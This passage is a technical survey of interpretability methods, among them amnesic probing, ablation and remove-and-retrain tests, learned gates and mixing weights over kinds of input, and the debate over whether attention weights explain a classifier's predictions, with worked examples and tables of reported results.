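The result also depends on the direction of copying. Suppose one head carries *wonderful* and another carries *superb* in a network that works like the either-one classifier. Copying either head's vector from a review with both words into a review with neither restores the whole output, so P = 1. Copying either vector in the opposite direction changes nothing, so a researcher who tried only that direction would wrongly conclude that neither head mattered.

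Erasure removes information about a property from a vector while changing the rest of the vector as little as possible. In the *Amnesic Probing* experiments on BERT, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until a probe could do no better than always giving the most common answer. As one control, they removed random directions instead. As another, they gave the property back as an additional input and retrained BERT's last step, which turns the vector into a word. If accuracy then recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

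BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94 per cent before any removal. All figures in the table are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the commonest answer | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
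| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not predict a model's use of a property. The probe was most accurate on types of name, whose removal lowered the model's accuracy by 11 points, and least accurate on grammatical relations, whose removal lowered it by 87. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only 0.085. The phrase boundaries remain the clearest support for this conclusion.

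The correlation itself is weaker evidence because it covers only six properties. Raw probe accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a probe has found, since a probe for names can be right 86 per cent of the time by always answering "not a name". Subtracting the accuracy of the most common answer from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy to 0.77. However, part of that loss is due to the number of directions removed, which was 738 of BERT's 768 for grammatical relations and only 36 for the start of a phrase.

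*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* shows how much the number of directions removed matters. In a repeat of the original procedure, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for grammatical relations and for fine parts of speech, so those runs gave no evidence that BERT used either property. Mean projection, which works from the average vector of each class, removed 41 directions for grammatical relations, where the original procedure had removed 779. Word accuracy fell to 79.5 per cent, compared with 94.0 after the removal of 41 random directions. With LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, it fell to 86.8. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but the estimated drop in accuracy from removing them shrinks from 87 points to between 7 and 15.

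Linear erasure also leaves information that a network can recover by nonlinear means. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. A small effect after erasing a property in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on it.

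### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting half the words in a text, setting a vector to 0, or shuffling a review's features produces an input unlike those in most training sets. If accuracy then falls, the cause may be the lost information or the unusual input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject one version of this worry. They say it is clear why a given trained model's output changed: the researcher replaced those words, and this model responds to the replacement in this way. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. They imagine a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score a word, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder token and uses the model's output for the placeholder.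 The model never saw that input in training, so its output depends largely on the starting parameters and other arbitrary choices. By the counterfactual definition, the score is still a true measure of reliance, but only relative to an alternative that nobody cares about.

Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removal matters by removing the same randomly chosen words in five ways. They cut the words out, replaced them with the placeholder, set their embeddings to zero, blocked attention to them, or averaged the predictions over substitutes that a language model proposed. Accuracy fell least with the placeholder and with blocked attention. For BERT on film reviews, setting embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the placeholder did. A difference of this size could easily be mistaken for a difference in how much the model relies on the words.

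Deleted words can be replaced with real words, but this may make the measured effect too small. *ICE* (2026), which takes its substitutes from similar text, warns that they may carry some of the same signal as the deleted words.

Another remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts as well as ordinary ones. Hase and colleagues added to every training batch a copy of each text with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between methods of removal. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach with placeholders. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts a score as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions of a kind used in the model's training.

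Training a model on incomplete texts changes the model being measured. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short documents, Hase and colleagues used random search to look for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. The best sets they found reduced it by 56 points in ordinary models but by only 32 in models trained on incomplete texts. They attribute such gaps to ordinary models being unused to incomplete texts. Some of the gap could also reflect a real difference in reliance, because a model trained on incomplete texts may have learned to rely on more words at once. The method works best for a model that someone is about to train, and it can't show what an existing model relies on.

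### Tests that involve more training

In a conflict test, the researcher fine-tunes a model, or trains it further, on a small labelled dataset in which two features always agree. For example, every positive review might be long and contain *wonderful*, while every negative review is short and lacks the word. The features disagree in the test examples, which are short reviews that contain *wonderful* and long ones that do not. The result is the share of the model's predictions that follow the word instead of the length. MSGS, a collection of such tests, compares grammatical features with superficial ones.

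The result shows which feature the model learns to use when the data favour neither, but not what it relied on before fine-tuning. The forced choice also hides weaker influences. If *wonderful* moves the score by 4 and length moves it by 1, the word determines every verdict and the result is 100 per cent, even though length affects every score. A result of 50 per cent is even harder to interpret, because the model may weigh the features equally or ignore both.

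The other approach is to remove a feature and train again. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) developed the best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR tests methods that score the importance of each part of an input. The researcher replaces the highest-scoring 10 per cent of every image with a uniform colour, in both the training and the test data, then trains a new network from scratch and records its accuracy. The researcher repeats this for 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall faster than after random removal. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each percentage.

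Their control experiment shows the problem with strange inputs most clearly. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a network trained on whole photographs was right 76.7 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when 90 per cent of each photograph was removed at random, but a network trained on photographs with the same amount missing reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, but the first network could not use it. Plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random at finding important pixels when judged by ROAR.

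However, because ROAR retrains the model, it measures algorithm reliance, not the reliance of the network that produced the scores. Duplicated information in the input can therefore hide what that network used.

Madsen and colleagues adapted ROAR to text and tried to fix a problem with redundant words. If a review says *The movie is great. I really liked it*, a new model can learn from *liked* after the researcher masks *great*, so accuracy hardly changes even if the original model relied on *great*. In their recursive version, the researcher masks the 10 per cent of words with the highest scores, retrains, calculates new scores from the new model, and masks the next 10 per cent. The second round should then find *liked*. On hospital notes about diabetes, which average about 2,200 words and are very repetitive, gradients did better than random masking only in the recursive version. Across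 eight datasets and two kinds of network, no scoring method was consistently best. The ranking changed with both the task and the model, so a result about one network may not hold for another.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed importance maps of images in ways that could not add information about the network, yet the maps' ROAR results often improved. They trace this to ROAR's bias towards blurry maps. A better ROAR result is therefore not enough to show that one set of scores describes the network more accurately than another.

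### Comparing checkpoints

Showing that reliance on a feature rose or fell during training requires the same measurement at two or more checkpoints. Each checkpoint should be tested on the same texts, preferably ones that were not in the training data, because a later checkpoint may have memorised texts it was trained on.

The intervention should follow the same rule at every checkpoint, though the numbers it uses may change. For mean ablation, the researcher has to recalculate the average each time, because an average from step 1,000 may be an unusual value for the network at step 100,000. The directions that encode a property can also change, so an erasure needs new probes. If the new probes remove more directions than the old ones did, the extra damage alone may produce a larger effect. Removing random directions or words in equal numbers at each checkpoint helps to separate a change in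 reliance on one feature from a change in the network's sensitivity to damage in general.

Several training runs from different starting values are also necessary. If the effect of an ablation changes between two checkpoints by −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.0 and +0.1 in five runs, the average change is −0.1, but the runs vary so much that this is little evidence of a fall. A researcher with only the first run would have reported a large fall.

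An ablation's measured effect can grow or shrink over training depending on whether it is expressed in absolute or relative terms. Suppose that an ablation raises a language model's loss from 4.0 to 4.4 early in training and from 2.0 to 2.3 late in training. The absolute increase falls from 0.4 to 0.3, while the relative increase rises from 10 to 15 per cent. A paper that reported only one of these measures could therefore suggest that reliance had fallen or that it had risen, depending on which it chose.

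The effect of an ablation can also be measured in perplexity. If the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct word, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The ablation then raises perplexity from 54.6 to 81.5 early in training, an increase of 49 per cent, and from 7.4 to 10.0 late in training, an increase of 35 per cent. The relative effect on perplexity falls during training, while the relative effect on loss rises. For this kind of loss, the absolute difference is simpler to interpret because it corresponds to a proportional fall in the typical probability of the correct word, by a third in the early model and by a quarter in the late one. Other purposes may call for another scale, and readers can calculate the one they need if a paper gives all four losses.

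## Learned weights over kinds of input and what their changes mean

A network that mixes two or three representations of each word has only two or three mixing weights per word, so changes in these weights are much easier to follow than changes in a full set of attention distributions.

### Dynamic meta-embeddings

In the 2010s, developers of text models often started with a ready-made table of word vectors, such as GloVe or FastText, which other researchers had calculated from huge collections of text. It was hard to predict which table would suit a given task. In *Dynamic Meta-Embeddings for Improved Sentence Representations*, Kiela, Wang and Cho (2018) gave a network several tables at once and used training to set how much weight each one received.

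The tables may have vectors with different numbers of entries, so the network first projects them all to a common size. For table i and word j,

w′_ij = P_i w_ij + b_i

where training sets the matrix P_i and the vector b_i separately for each table. The network then scores each projected vector by its dot product with a learned vector a, and softmax turns the scores into weights α_ij that sum to 1 over the tables. The word's final vector is the weighted sum Σ_i α_ij w′_ij, and a two-way LSTM turns the sequence of these vectors into a representation of the sentence. In a second version, the scores come from a very small LSTM that runs over the sentence, so the same word can have different weights in different sentences. This freedom made little difference in practice. In one network with GloVe and FastText vectors, only about twenty words in the validation data had weights that varied at all,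 and they were typically words such as *trains* and *pitches*, which can be nouns or verbs.

A weight says nothing about the size of the vector it multiplies. Kiela and colleagues therefore define each table's contribution as a share that includes the norm, ‖·‖, which is the square root of the sum of a vector's squared entries:

β_ij = ‖α_ij w′_ij‖ / Σ_k ‖α_kj w′_kj‖

Suppose one table has a weight of 0.3 and a vector with a norm of 10, while another has a weight of 0.7 and a norm of 2. The weighted norms are 3.0 and 1.4, so the first table's share is 68 per cent despite its smaller weight. Kiela and colleagues introduce this share for their analysis but call the results that follow attention weights, so it is not entirely clear whether they plotted the shares or the weights.

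The patterns in the learned weights are mostly easy to understand. In a network with six embedding tables, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, GloVe received the highest weights overall, with an especially large lead on rare words. The network gave most of the weight to three of the six tables for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but spread it more evenly for function words. Another network, which matched captions to photographs, could combine a word's FastText vector with a visual vector, made by averaging image features from photographs of what the word names. It gave more weight to the visual vectors of words that people had rated as more concrete.

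A third network had tables calculated from novels, Wikipedia and film subtitles. The novel table had high weights on fiction and the Wikipedia table had high weights on travel guides, as one would expect. But on transcripts of telephone calls, the novel table also had a higher weight than the subtitle table, although subtitles consist largely of speech.

Kiela and colleagues also used the weights to judge tables that other researchers had adapted for particular purposes. LEAR is a table adjusted to reflect which words entail which others, as *dog* entails *animal*. In a network for sentence inference, LEAR had an average weight of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for the table it was derived from, and its weight on verbs was 0.75. In a network for film reviews, a version of GloVe adjusted for sentiment had a weight of 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the original, and Kiela and colleagues concluded that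 the adjusted version was less useful.

The weights alone do not support that conclusion. LEAR and its source table hold much of the same information, so a network might do almost as well after losing either one, regardless of which had the higher weight. Kiela and colleagues did not test this by removing or swapping either table in the trained network.

### Networks that do as well without the weights

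In the same experiments, Kiela and colleagues trained networks that simply added up the projected vectors, with no weights at all. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five training runs for the two inference datasets (SNLI and MultiNLI) and ten for the film reviews:

| Method | SNLI | MultiNLI | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 86.3 | 74.4 | 89.0 |
| Weights from the word's vectors | 86.2 | 74.4 | 88.7 |
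| Weights from the sentence | 86.4 | 74.1 | 89.2 |

The standard deviations between runs were 0.2 to 0.6 points, as large as most of these differences. Kiela and colleagues welcome the result because the weights make a network easier to interpret without reducing its accuracy. But the network also does these tasks equally well without the weights, so it is doubtful that they reflect choices the network relies on to succeed.

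The unweighted network may still have relied on some tables more than others. It learned a separate projection for each table, and a projection can enlarge some vectors and shrink others almost to nothing. A network without learned weights over its tables can therefore depend almost entirely on one of them.

Weighting seems to help more when the kinds of input differ more. *FAME* (Lange, Adel and colleagues, 2020) combined four kinds of vectors, which came from characters, pieces of words, FastText, and the output of XLM-R, a large transformer. Their sizes ranged from 50 to 1,024 entries. On nine of ten word-labelling tasks, such as finding names or parts of speech, a network with ordinary attention weights scored 0.1 to 2.0 points higher than one that averaged the four vectors. On the tenth, finding Spanish names, averaging was 0.3 points better. These comparisons are between separately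 trained networks, so they show that weighting can help a network learn, but not what any one network relies on.

FAME calculates its weights partly from features of each word, including its length, frequency and pattern of capitals. In clinical notes, the weights on the two kinds of vector built from pieces of words rose for long and rare words, which ordinary tables of word vectors often lack. The finding is plausible, but the design also made it likely, because length and frequency are direct inputs to the weights.

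Lange and colleagues report that FastText and XLM-R had the highest weights and also performed best when used alone. In finding names in English news, these two scored 90.5 and 89.2, compared with 86.4 for pieces of words and 77.0 for characters. The researchers infer that the attention weights select suitable inputs. However, the weights they plot are for clinical notes, not news, and each score comes from a separate network trained on only one kind of input. An input that does badly alone can still supply information that the others lack.

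The weights also depend on details of the network unrelated to the tables. In their experiments with specialised vectors, Kiela and colleagues found that the method of normalising the weights and the depth of the network both significantly influenced the weights. The figure of 0.67 for LEAR is therefore partly a result of one network's design. With a sigmoid in place of softmax, for instance, the weights need not sum to 1, so two tables can both have a weight of 0.9, and one weight can rise without the other falling. On film reviews, with all six tables, the sigmoid version was slightly more accurate, at 89.8 per cent against 89.3 for softmax.

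### Word–character gates

The norms matter most where the two kinds of input differ greatly in size, as they did in Miyamoto and Cho's language model. Its gate g mixes a word vector and a character vector as (1 − g)·x_word + g·x_char. The gates in the trained networks were generally small, but Miyamoto and Cho warn against taking this as evidence that the networks made little use of spelling. For the 1,000 most frequent words in a collection of film reviews, the mean norm was 52.77 for the character vectors and 6.27 for the word vectors, so a small gate was needed just to offset the difference.

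The two terms have equal norms when g × 52.77 = (1 − g) × 6.27, which gives g = 6.27 / 59.04, or about 0.106. The character term is larger at any gate value above that. At g = 0.25, the terms have norms of 13.2 and 4.7, so the character term makes up about 74 per cent of the sum of the two norms. This calculation uses average norms and is only an illustration. Individual words have different norms, rare words are not among the 1,000, and a network trained with a different gate would have learned vectors of different sizes.

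An input can also make up a large share of the norm without providing a large share of the useful information. Miyamoto and Cho trained other networks with the gate fixed at 0.25 for every word. On film reviews, one of these had a test perplexity of 72.1, hardly better than the 72.8 of a network that used word vectors alone.

In several studies, gates tended to put more weight on characters for rarer words. Miyamoto and Cho found this in the networks they trained in the ordinary way. Yang, Dhingra and colleagues (2016), in *Words or Characters?*, trained networks to answer questions about a passage, using a separate gate for each dimension of the vector. The words with the highest gates were mostly rare names and technical terms, such as *Jumonville*, *Untersee* and *Chlamydomonas*, and those with the lowest were common function words such as *but*, *because* and *before*. Balazs and Matsuo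 (2019), in *Gating Mechanisms for Combining Character and Word-level Word Representations*, found average gates between 0.26 and 0.56, with higher values for rarer words.

The usual explanation, which is probably partly right, is that training updates a rare word's table entry too few times for it to become informative, so the network relies on the spelling. But the high gates on rare words may also be partly a default, because Miyamoto and Cho compute the gate from the table entry, as g = σ(v·x_word + b), where v and b are learned. If a rare word's entry has barely moved from its small random starting values, v·x_word will be close to 0, and the gate will be close to σ(b) whatever the word is. Training may then have moved the gates of common words away from this default. Yang and colleagues raise a related worry, that a word vector may not contain enough information to set the gate well,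 and their own gates also receive the word's frequency, its part of speech and whether it is a name.

Sensible-looking gates do not guarantee better results either. When Yang and colleagues predicted the hashtags of tweets, their model with a single gate per word ranked the right tag first 29.7 per cent of the time, compared with 29.6 per cent when they joined the two vectors instead. Using a separate gate for each dimension raised this to 30.7 per cent. Balazs and Matsuo found that separate gates produced word vectors whose similarities matched human judgements much more closely. However, none of their methods for adding characters classified sentences significantly better than word vectors alone.

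A change in the training schedule shows how loosely gates and performance can be connected. Miyamoto and Cho trained some of their networks on word vectors alone for one or two passes through the data, then on character vectors alone for as many, and only afterwards on both together. After this pre-training, the gates had a weaker relation to word frequency. The test perplexities hardly changed:

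| Dataset | Without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (news) | 113.9 | 112.9 |
| BBC (news) | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Film reviews | 72.3 | 71.5 |

Miyamoto and Cho conjecture that there is more than one good way to combine words and characters, in which case the two networks would differ in their reliance on spelling. The networks may instead rely on spelling to a similar degree but differ in the norms of their vectors. Miyamoto and Cho do not give separate norms for the two kinds of network, so we cannot tell from the gates which explanation is right.

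### From a change in weight to a change in contribution

The same ambiguity arises when a weight changes during training. Suppose that everything after the weighted sum is linear, as in a simple classifier, so the score is a sum of one term for each kind of input. Each term is a contribution c = α·s, where α is the weight and s is the effect on the score that the vector would have at full weight. Between a first checkpoint and a second, the contribution changes by

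Δc = α₂s₂ − α₁s₁

This difference splits exactly into two parts:

Δc = ½(s₁ + s₂)·Δα + ½(α₁ + α₂)·Δs

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the mixed terms α₁s₂ and α₂s₁ cancel. The first part is the change in weight times the average effect, and the second is the change in effect times the average weight. A plot of α omits the second part and does not determine the size of the first, which also depends on s.

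Suppose α falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while s rises from 2 to 5. The average effect is 3.5 and the average weight is 0.4, so

Δc = 3.5 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 3 = −0.7 + 1.2 = 0.5

The contribution rises from 1.0 to 1.5 even though the weight falls by 40 per cent. If there is only one other kind of input, its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If its effect stays at 2, its contribution rises from 1.0 to 1.4, so the kind of input whose weight fell now contributes slightly more to the score than the one whose weight rose.

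For positive values, c₂/c₁ = (α₂/α₁)·(s₂/s₁), so the contribution grows when this product is greater than 1. When a weight falls by 40 per cent, the contribution still grows if s rises by more than two thirds. Changes that large are quite possible early in training, when the vectors are far from their final values. They may be rarer late in training, so a weight curve is easier to interpret then, provided someone has checked that the vectors have settled.

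If the layers after the sum are not linear, s has no single value. Researchers can estimate it with a gradient, which has the weaknesses described earlier, or use the norm-corrected share β instead. But β does not account for direction. A long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on later layers, and two long vectors may largely cancel each other out. Much the same problem affects the value vectors inside transformers.

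The weights can even change while the network's calculation stays exactly the same. Suppose a network mixes two kinds of input with fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If the weights change to 0.2 and 0.8, while the first projection (P and b) is multiplied by 2.5 and the second by 0.625, the sum stays the same for every possible text, because 0.2 × 2.5 and 0.8 × 0.625 both equal 0.5. The output and the reliance on each kind of input are also unchanged, yet a plot of the weights would show one falling by more than half. The contributions c and the shares β do not change, because the changes of scale cancel out.

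The match is exact only if a weight is the same for all words. Where weights vary from word to word and must sum to 1, a single change of scale cannot offset a shift in all of them. Differences between words within one network, such as the higher gates on rare words, are therefore harder to attribute to scale than a weight's overall level or its drift between checkpoints. Interpreting these differences still requires checking the norms, which may also vary with word frequency.

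The choice of weight can affect what a network learns even when it doesn't limit what the network could calculate. A network with a fixed gate of g = 0.5 could reproduce any network with g = 0.25 by multiplying its word vectors by 1.5 and its character vectors by 0.5. Yet on film reviews, Miyamoto and Cho obtained a test perplexity of 72.1 with g = 0.25 and 107.3 with g = 0.5. The gap must come from training. The gate scales both the vector from each kind of input and the gradient that flows back to it, so it changes how fast the network learns each kind of vector.

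Reliance concerns how the score changes when the input changes, so even an exact record of c would not measure it. Suppose that at the first checkpoint a kind of input contributes 1.0 to the score of every favourable review and −1.0 to that of every unfavourable one, and that at the second checkpoint it contributes 1.5 and 1.3. Replacing only this input's vectors in a favourable review with those from an unfavourable one lowers the score by 2.0 at the first checkpoint and by 0.2 at the second. The contribution to favourable reviews has grown by 50% while reliance has fallen by 90%, because most of the later contribution is a constant added to every review's score, which only shifts the threshold.

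Contributions also leave out the indirect effects of a change. In Miyamoto and Cho's network, replacing a word's table entry also changes the gate, which changes how much of the character vector gets through. The term (1 − g)·x_word does not include that effect. A network may also work without a term that is currently large, because the spelling of a common word identifies it just as well as its table entry does. Only an intervention, such as giving the network another word's character vector, can reveal this.

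### Gates recorded during training

Kiela and colleagues ended by suggesting a study of how the weights change during training. Very little published work has done this for kinds of input in text-only models. The studies of word–character gates described here compare finished networks. The closest examples of weights plotted over training come from translation systems that receive a picture along with the text.

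Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, trained such a system on about 29,000 image captions. For each word, the system multiplies each dimension of an image vector by a gate between 0 and 1, then adds the result to the word's text vector, which is never scaled down. The average gate began a little above 0.5, was about 0.48 after the first pass through the data and then fell gradually to almost zero. In the finished system it was below 10⁻¹⁴ on every test set.

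By the end of this curve, the weight has fallen so far that it is good evidence on its own. By the formula for c, the image vectors would have had to become many trillions of times more influential to compensate, so the finished system cannot have made any real use of the pictures on these captions.

The gate values from early in training are much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues say that the model relied heavily on images at first, possibly because the image features came from a pretrained network, whereas the text encoder started from random values. But a sigmoid gives 0.5 when its input is 0, so an untrained sigmoid gate will usually start near 0.5 whether or not the images help. Swapping the images at early checkpoints would have distinguished between the two explanations.

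In another experiment, Wu and colleagues hid about 45 per cent of the words in the captions, so that a picture could supply missing information. They trained two kinds of system, one that received the caption's own picture (Gated Fusion) and one that searched a collection for suitable pictures (RMMT). They also trained a version of each with random noise in place of the image features. A text-only system scored 11.4 BLEU.

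| System | Average gate, pictures | Average gate, noise | BLEU, pictures | BLEU, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated Fusion | 0.047 | 0.032 | 14.8 | 11.4 |
| RMMT | 0.011 | 0.010 | 16.7 | 12.1 |

RMMT's gates were almost the same with pictures as with noise, but RMMT beat the text-only system by 5.3 points with pictures and 0.7 with noise. Comparing the two systems also counts against reading reliance from the gates, because Gated Fusion's gate was four times as high as RMMT's, yet Gated Fusion gained less from its pictures. Wu and colleagues knew that gates can mislead. They found that image vectors in an earlier system by other researchers were about ten times smaller than the text vectors, and called it "meaningless" to interpret the gate.

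Swapping the pictures given to a trained system is a better test, if one compares the translations. *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* (2023) also compares the gates. It reports an average gate of 0.000781 with the right pictures and 0.000780 with random ones, and presents this as support for the view that the pictures contribute little information. The nearly unchanged average is weak evidence, because the gate multiplies an image vector that changes with the picture. The gate's tiny size is more relevant, though its effect also depends on how large the image vectors are.

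Vijayan, Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *Adding Multimodal Capabilities to a Text-only Translation Model*, started their gates at 0 instead. They froze the parameters of a finished translation model and inserted new layers that read from a picture, each with two gates. They trained the new layers first on captions with the words for visible objects masked, then on a smaller set of captions. The gates moved away from 0, but those that directly scale the image information never exceeded 0.035 in size. In Flamingo, an earlier model that answers questions about images and has the same kind of gate, the largest reached about 0.8. Vijayan and colleagues suggest that images may matter less for translation, given this gap.

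Their own tests support a more specific conclusion. One used ambiguous sentences such as *Get away from the float!*, where only the picture shows whether the float is a swimming aid or a carnival wagon. The other used ordinary captions:

| Input | Ambiguous sentences (0.50 = no use of the picture) | Ordinary captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Text and the right picture | 0.61 | 46.5 |
| Text and a random picture | 0.51 | 46.6 |
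| Text only | 0.50 | 46.4 |

These gates are stored parameters, so their values were the same in both tests. The model's translations of some ambiguous sentences depended on the picture, but its accuracy on ordinary captions did not depend on it at all. Vijayan and colleagues cite an analysis that found only about 2 per cent of these captions to be ambiguous in a way that the picture resolves. The gate values could not have reflected this difference between the datasets, and a gate of 0.035 was evidently large enough for the picture to affect some translations.

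At least one text-only model has a well-documented curve showing how a learned weight changed during training, although the weight mixes two ways of producing an output word, not two kinds of input. *Get To The Point* (2017) describes a system that summarises news articles. For each word of the summary, a number p_gen sets the share of the probability that comes from the system's general vocabulary, and the remaining 1 − p_gen comes from copying words out of the article. The average p_gen rose from about 0.30 to 0.53 during training, which the paper interprets as the system learning mostly to copy at first and then to generate about half the time.

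When the trained system summarized new articles, however, the average was 0.17. According to the paper, this is probably because the system receives the correct summary word by word during training, but in use has only the words it has produced. *Point-less* (2019) found the same gap, with 0.54 at the end of training and 0.18 at test time. A variant with dropout, a technique that randomly disables part of a network during training, raised the first figure to 0.67 and left the second at 0.17. The variant would therefore appear to copy less if judged only by its training curve.

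Gate values logged during training can differ, even in direction, from the values the gate takes in use. A researcher who wants to know the latter has to save checkpoints and run each one under the conditions of use.

### Layer weights that belong to a probe

Some studies report weights that change between checkpoints but are not part of the model. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) examined checkpoints of BERT from the start of training to step 2,000,000, in five runs with different starting values. For each checkpoint, they trained new probes on nine tasks, including parts of speech, topic and sentiment. Each probe learned a weight α_i for every layer i of BERT and classified words from the weighted mixture of the layers' vectors.

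They summarise the weights by a centre of gravity, Σ α_i·i, which is high when the probe draws mainly on late layers. Between steps 100 and 1,000 it dropped into the lower half of the network for every task. It then climbed until around step 10,000, and the values for different tasks gradually separated until about step 500,000. It ended up in lower layers for topic, in the middle for grammatical tasks, and higher up for sentiment and sentence inference. It varied little between the five runs.

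These curves resemble those of a gate, but they show which mixture of layers made a property easiest for a linear classifier to read. BERT never uses the probe's weights, and a model can leave readable information unused, as the experiments on phrase boundaries suggest. The curves therefore don't show that BERT shifted its reliance from one layer to another. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe the study as correlational and recommend targeted interventions to anyone interested in a particular task.

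The norm problem applies to probes too. If one layer's vectors grow during training, a probe can extract the same information with a smaller weight on that layer. The centre of gravity also doesn't show how the weight is spread across layers. It is 6 whether all the weight is on layer 6 or half is on layer 2 and half on layer 10.

*Subspace Chronicles* offers direct evidence that vectors keep changing after performance levels off. For each task, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angle between the directions that the probes used at successive checkpoints, where 0° means the same directions and 90° means entirely different ones. The angle was around 45° between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the probes' scores rose most steeply. It was still 5° to 20° at the end of training, long after the scores for parts of speech had settled. A change in the vectors enters the formula for Δc through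 Δs, so steady accuracy late in training does not alone justify leaving that term out.

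## Whether attention over words explains a classifier's prediction

A network that mixes several word tables can change its weights and keep its output if the vectors change to match. Attention over words can vary in a different way. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that a classifier can often give the same output with its attention on quite different words, and concluded that attention weights do not explain predictions. Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed much of their reasoning in *Attention is not not Explanation*, and many more papers on the question followed.

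Some of the disagreement was over what "explanation" means. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a model's output, from plausibility, how convincing it looks to people. The paper describes an imaginary system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's calculation. Human judgement therefore cannot establish faithfulness, the property Jain and Wallace wanted to test.

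### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a classifier's prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

They trained their main model, a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer, on seven yes-or-no classification tasks, question answering and natural language inference. For each text they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by how much the prediction changed when the word was left out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

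They also tried a much simpler encoder, which transforms each word's embedding separately, so that a hidden state contains nothing about the neighbouring words. The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure, with a range where the classes differed:

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
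| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Anaemia (hospital notes) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (question answering) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The contrast between the encoders follows largely from the calculation. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while they computed the gradients. For a classifier with output σ(Σ α_l W·h_l), the gradient score of the word x_t is then proportional to

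| Σ_l α_l W·(∂h_l/∂x_t) |

With the simple encoder, x_t affects only its own hidden state, so the sum reduces to α_t W·(∂h_t/∂x_t). The attention weight is a factor of this gradient, so the two agree to some extent by construction. In an LSTM, x_t affects every hidden state, so its gradient depends on the attention weights of all positions. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the low correlations.

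They also considered whether noise lowered τ, since most words in a text hardly matter and their order in a ranking is mostly random. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, and SNLI was the only exception for leave-one-out.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the argument convincing, but others have since disputed its premise. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes an experiment in which Neely and colleagues compared attention with five standard importance methods and found little agreement among any of them. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion for judging them. This is a good objection to comparisons with gradients,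 since two importance measures can disagree because they measure different things. It has less force against comparisons with leave-one-out deletion, which measures reliance directly, if narrowly. A τ of about 0.3 with leave-one-out deletion means that attention is a poor guide to how the words rank in importance, regardless of how well other methods agree.

### Different attention, same prediction

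To test their second premise, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in output. For many texts, this change was almost zero, even when one word had originally held most of the attention.

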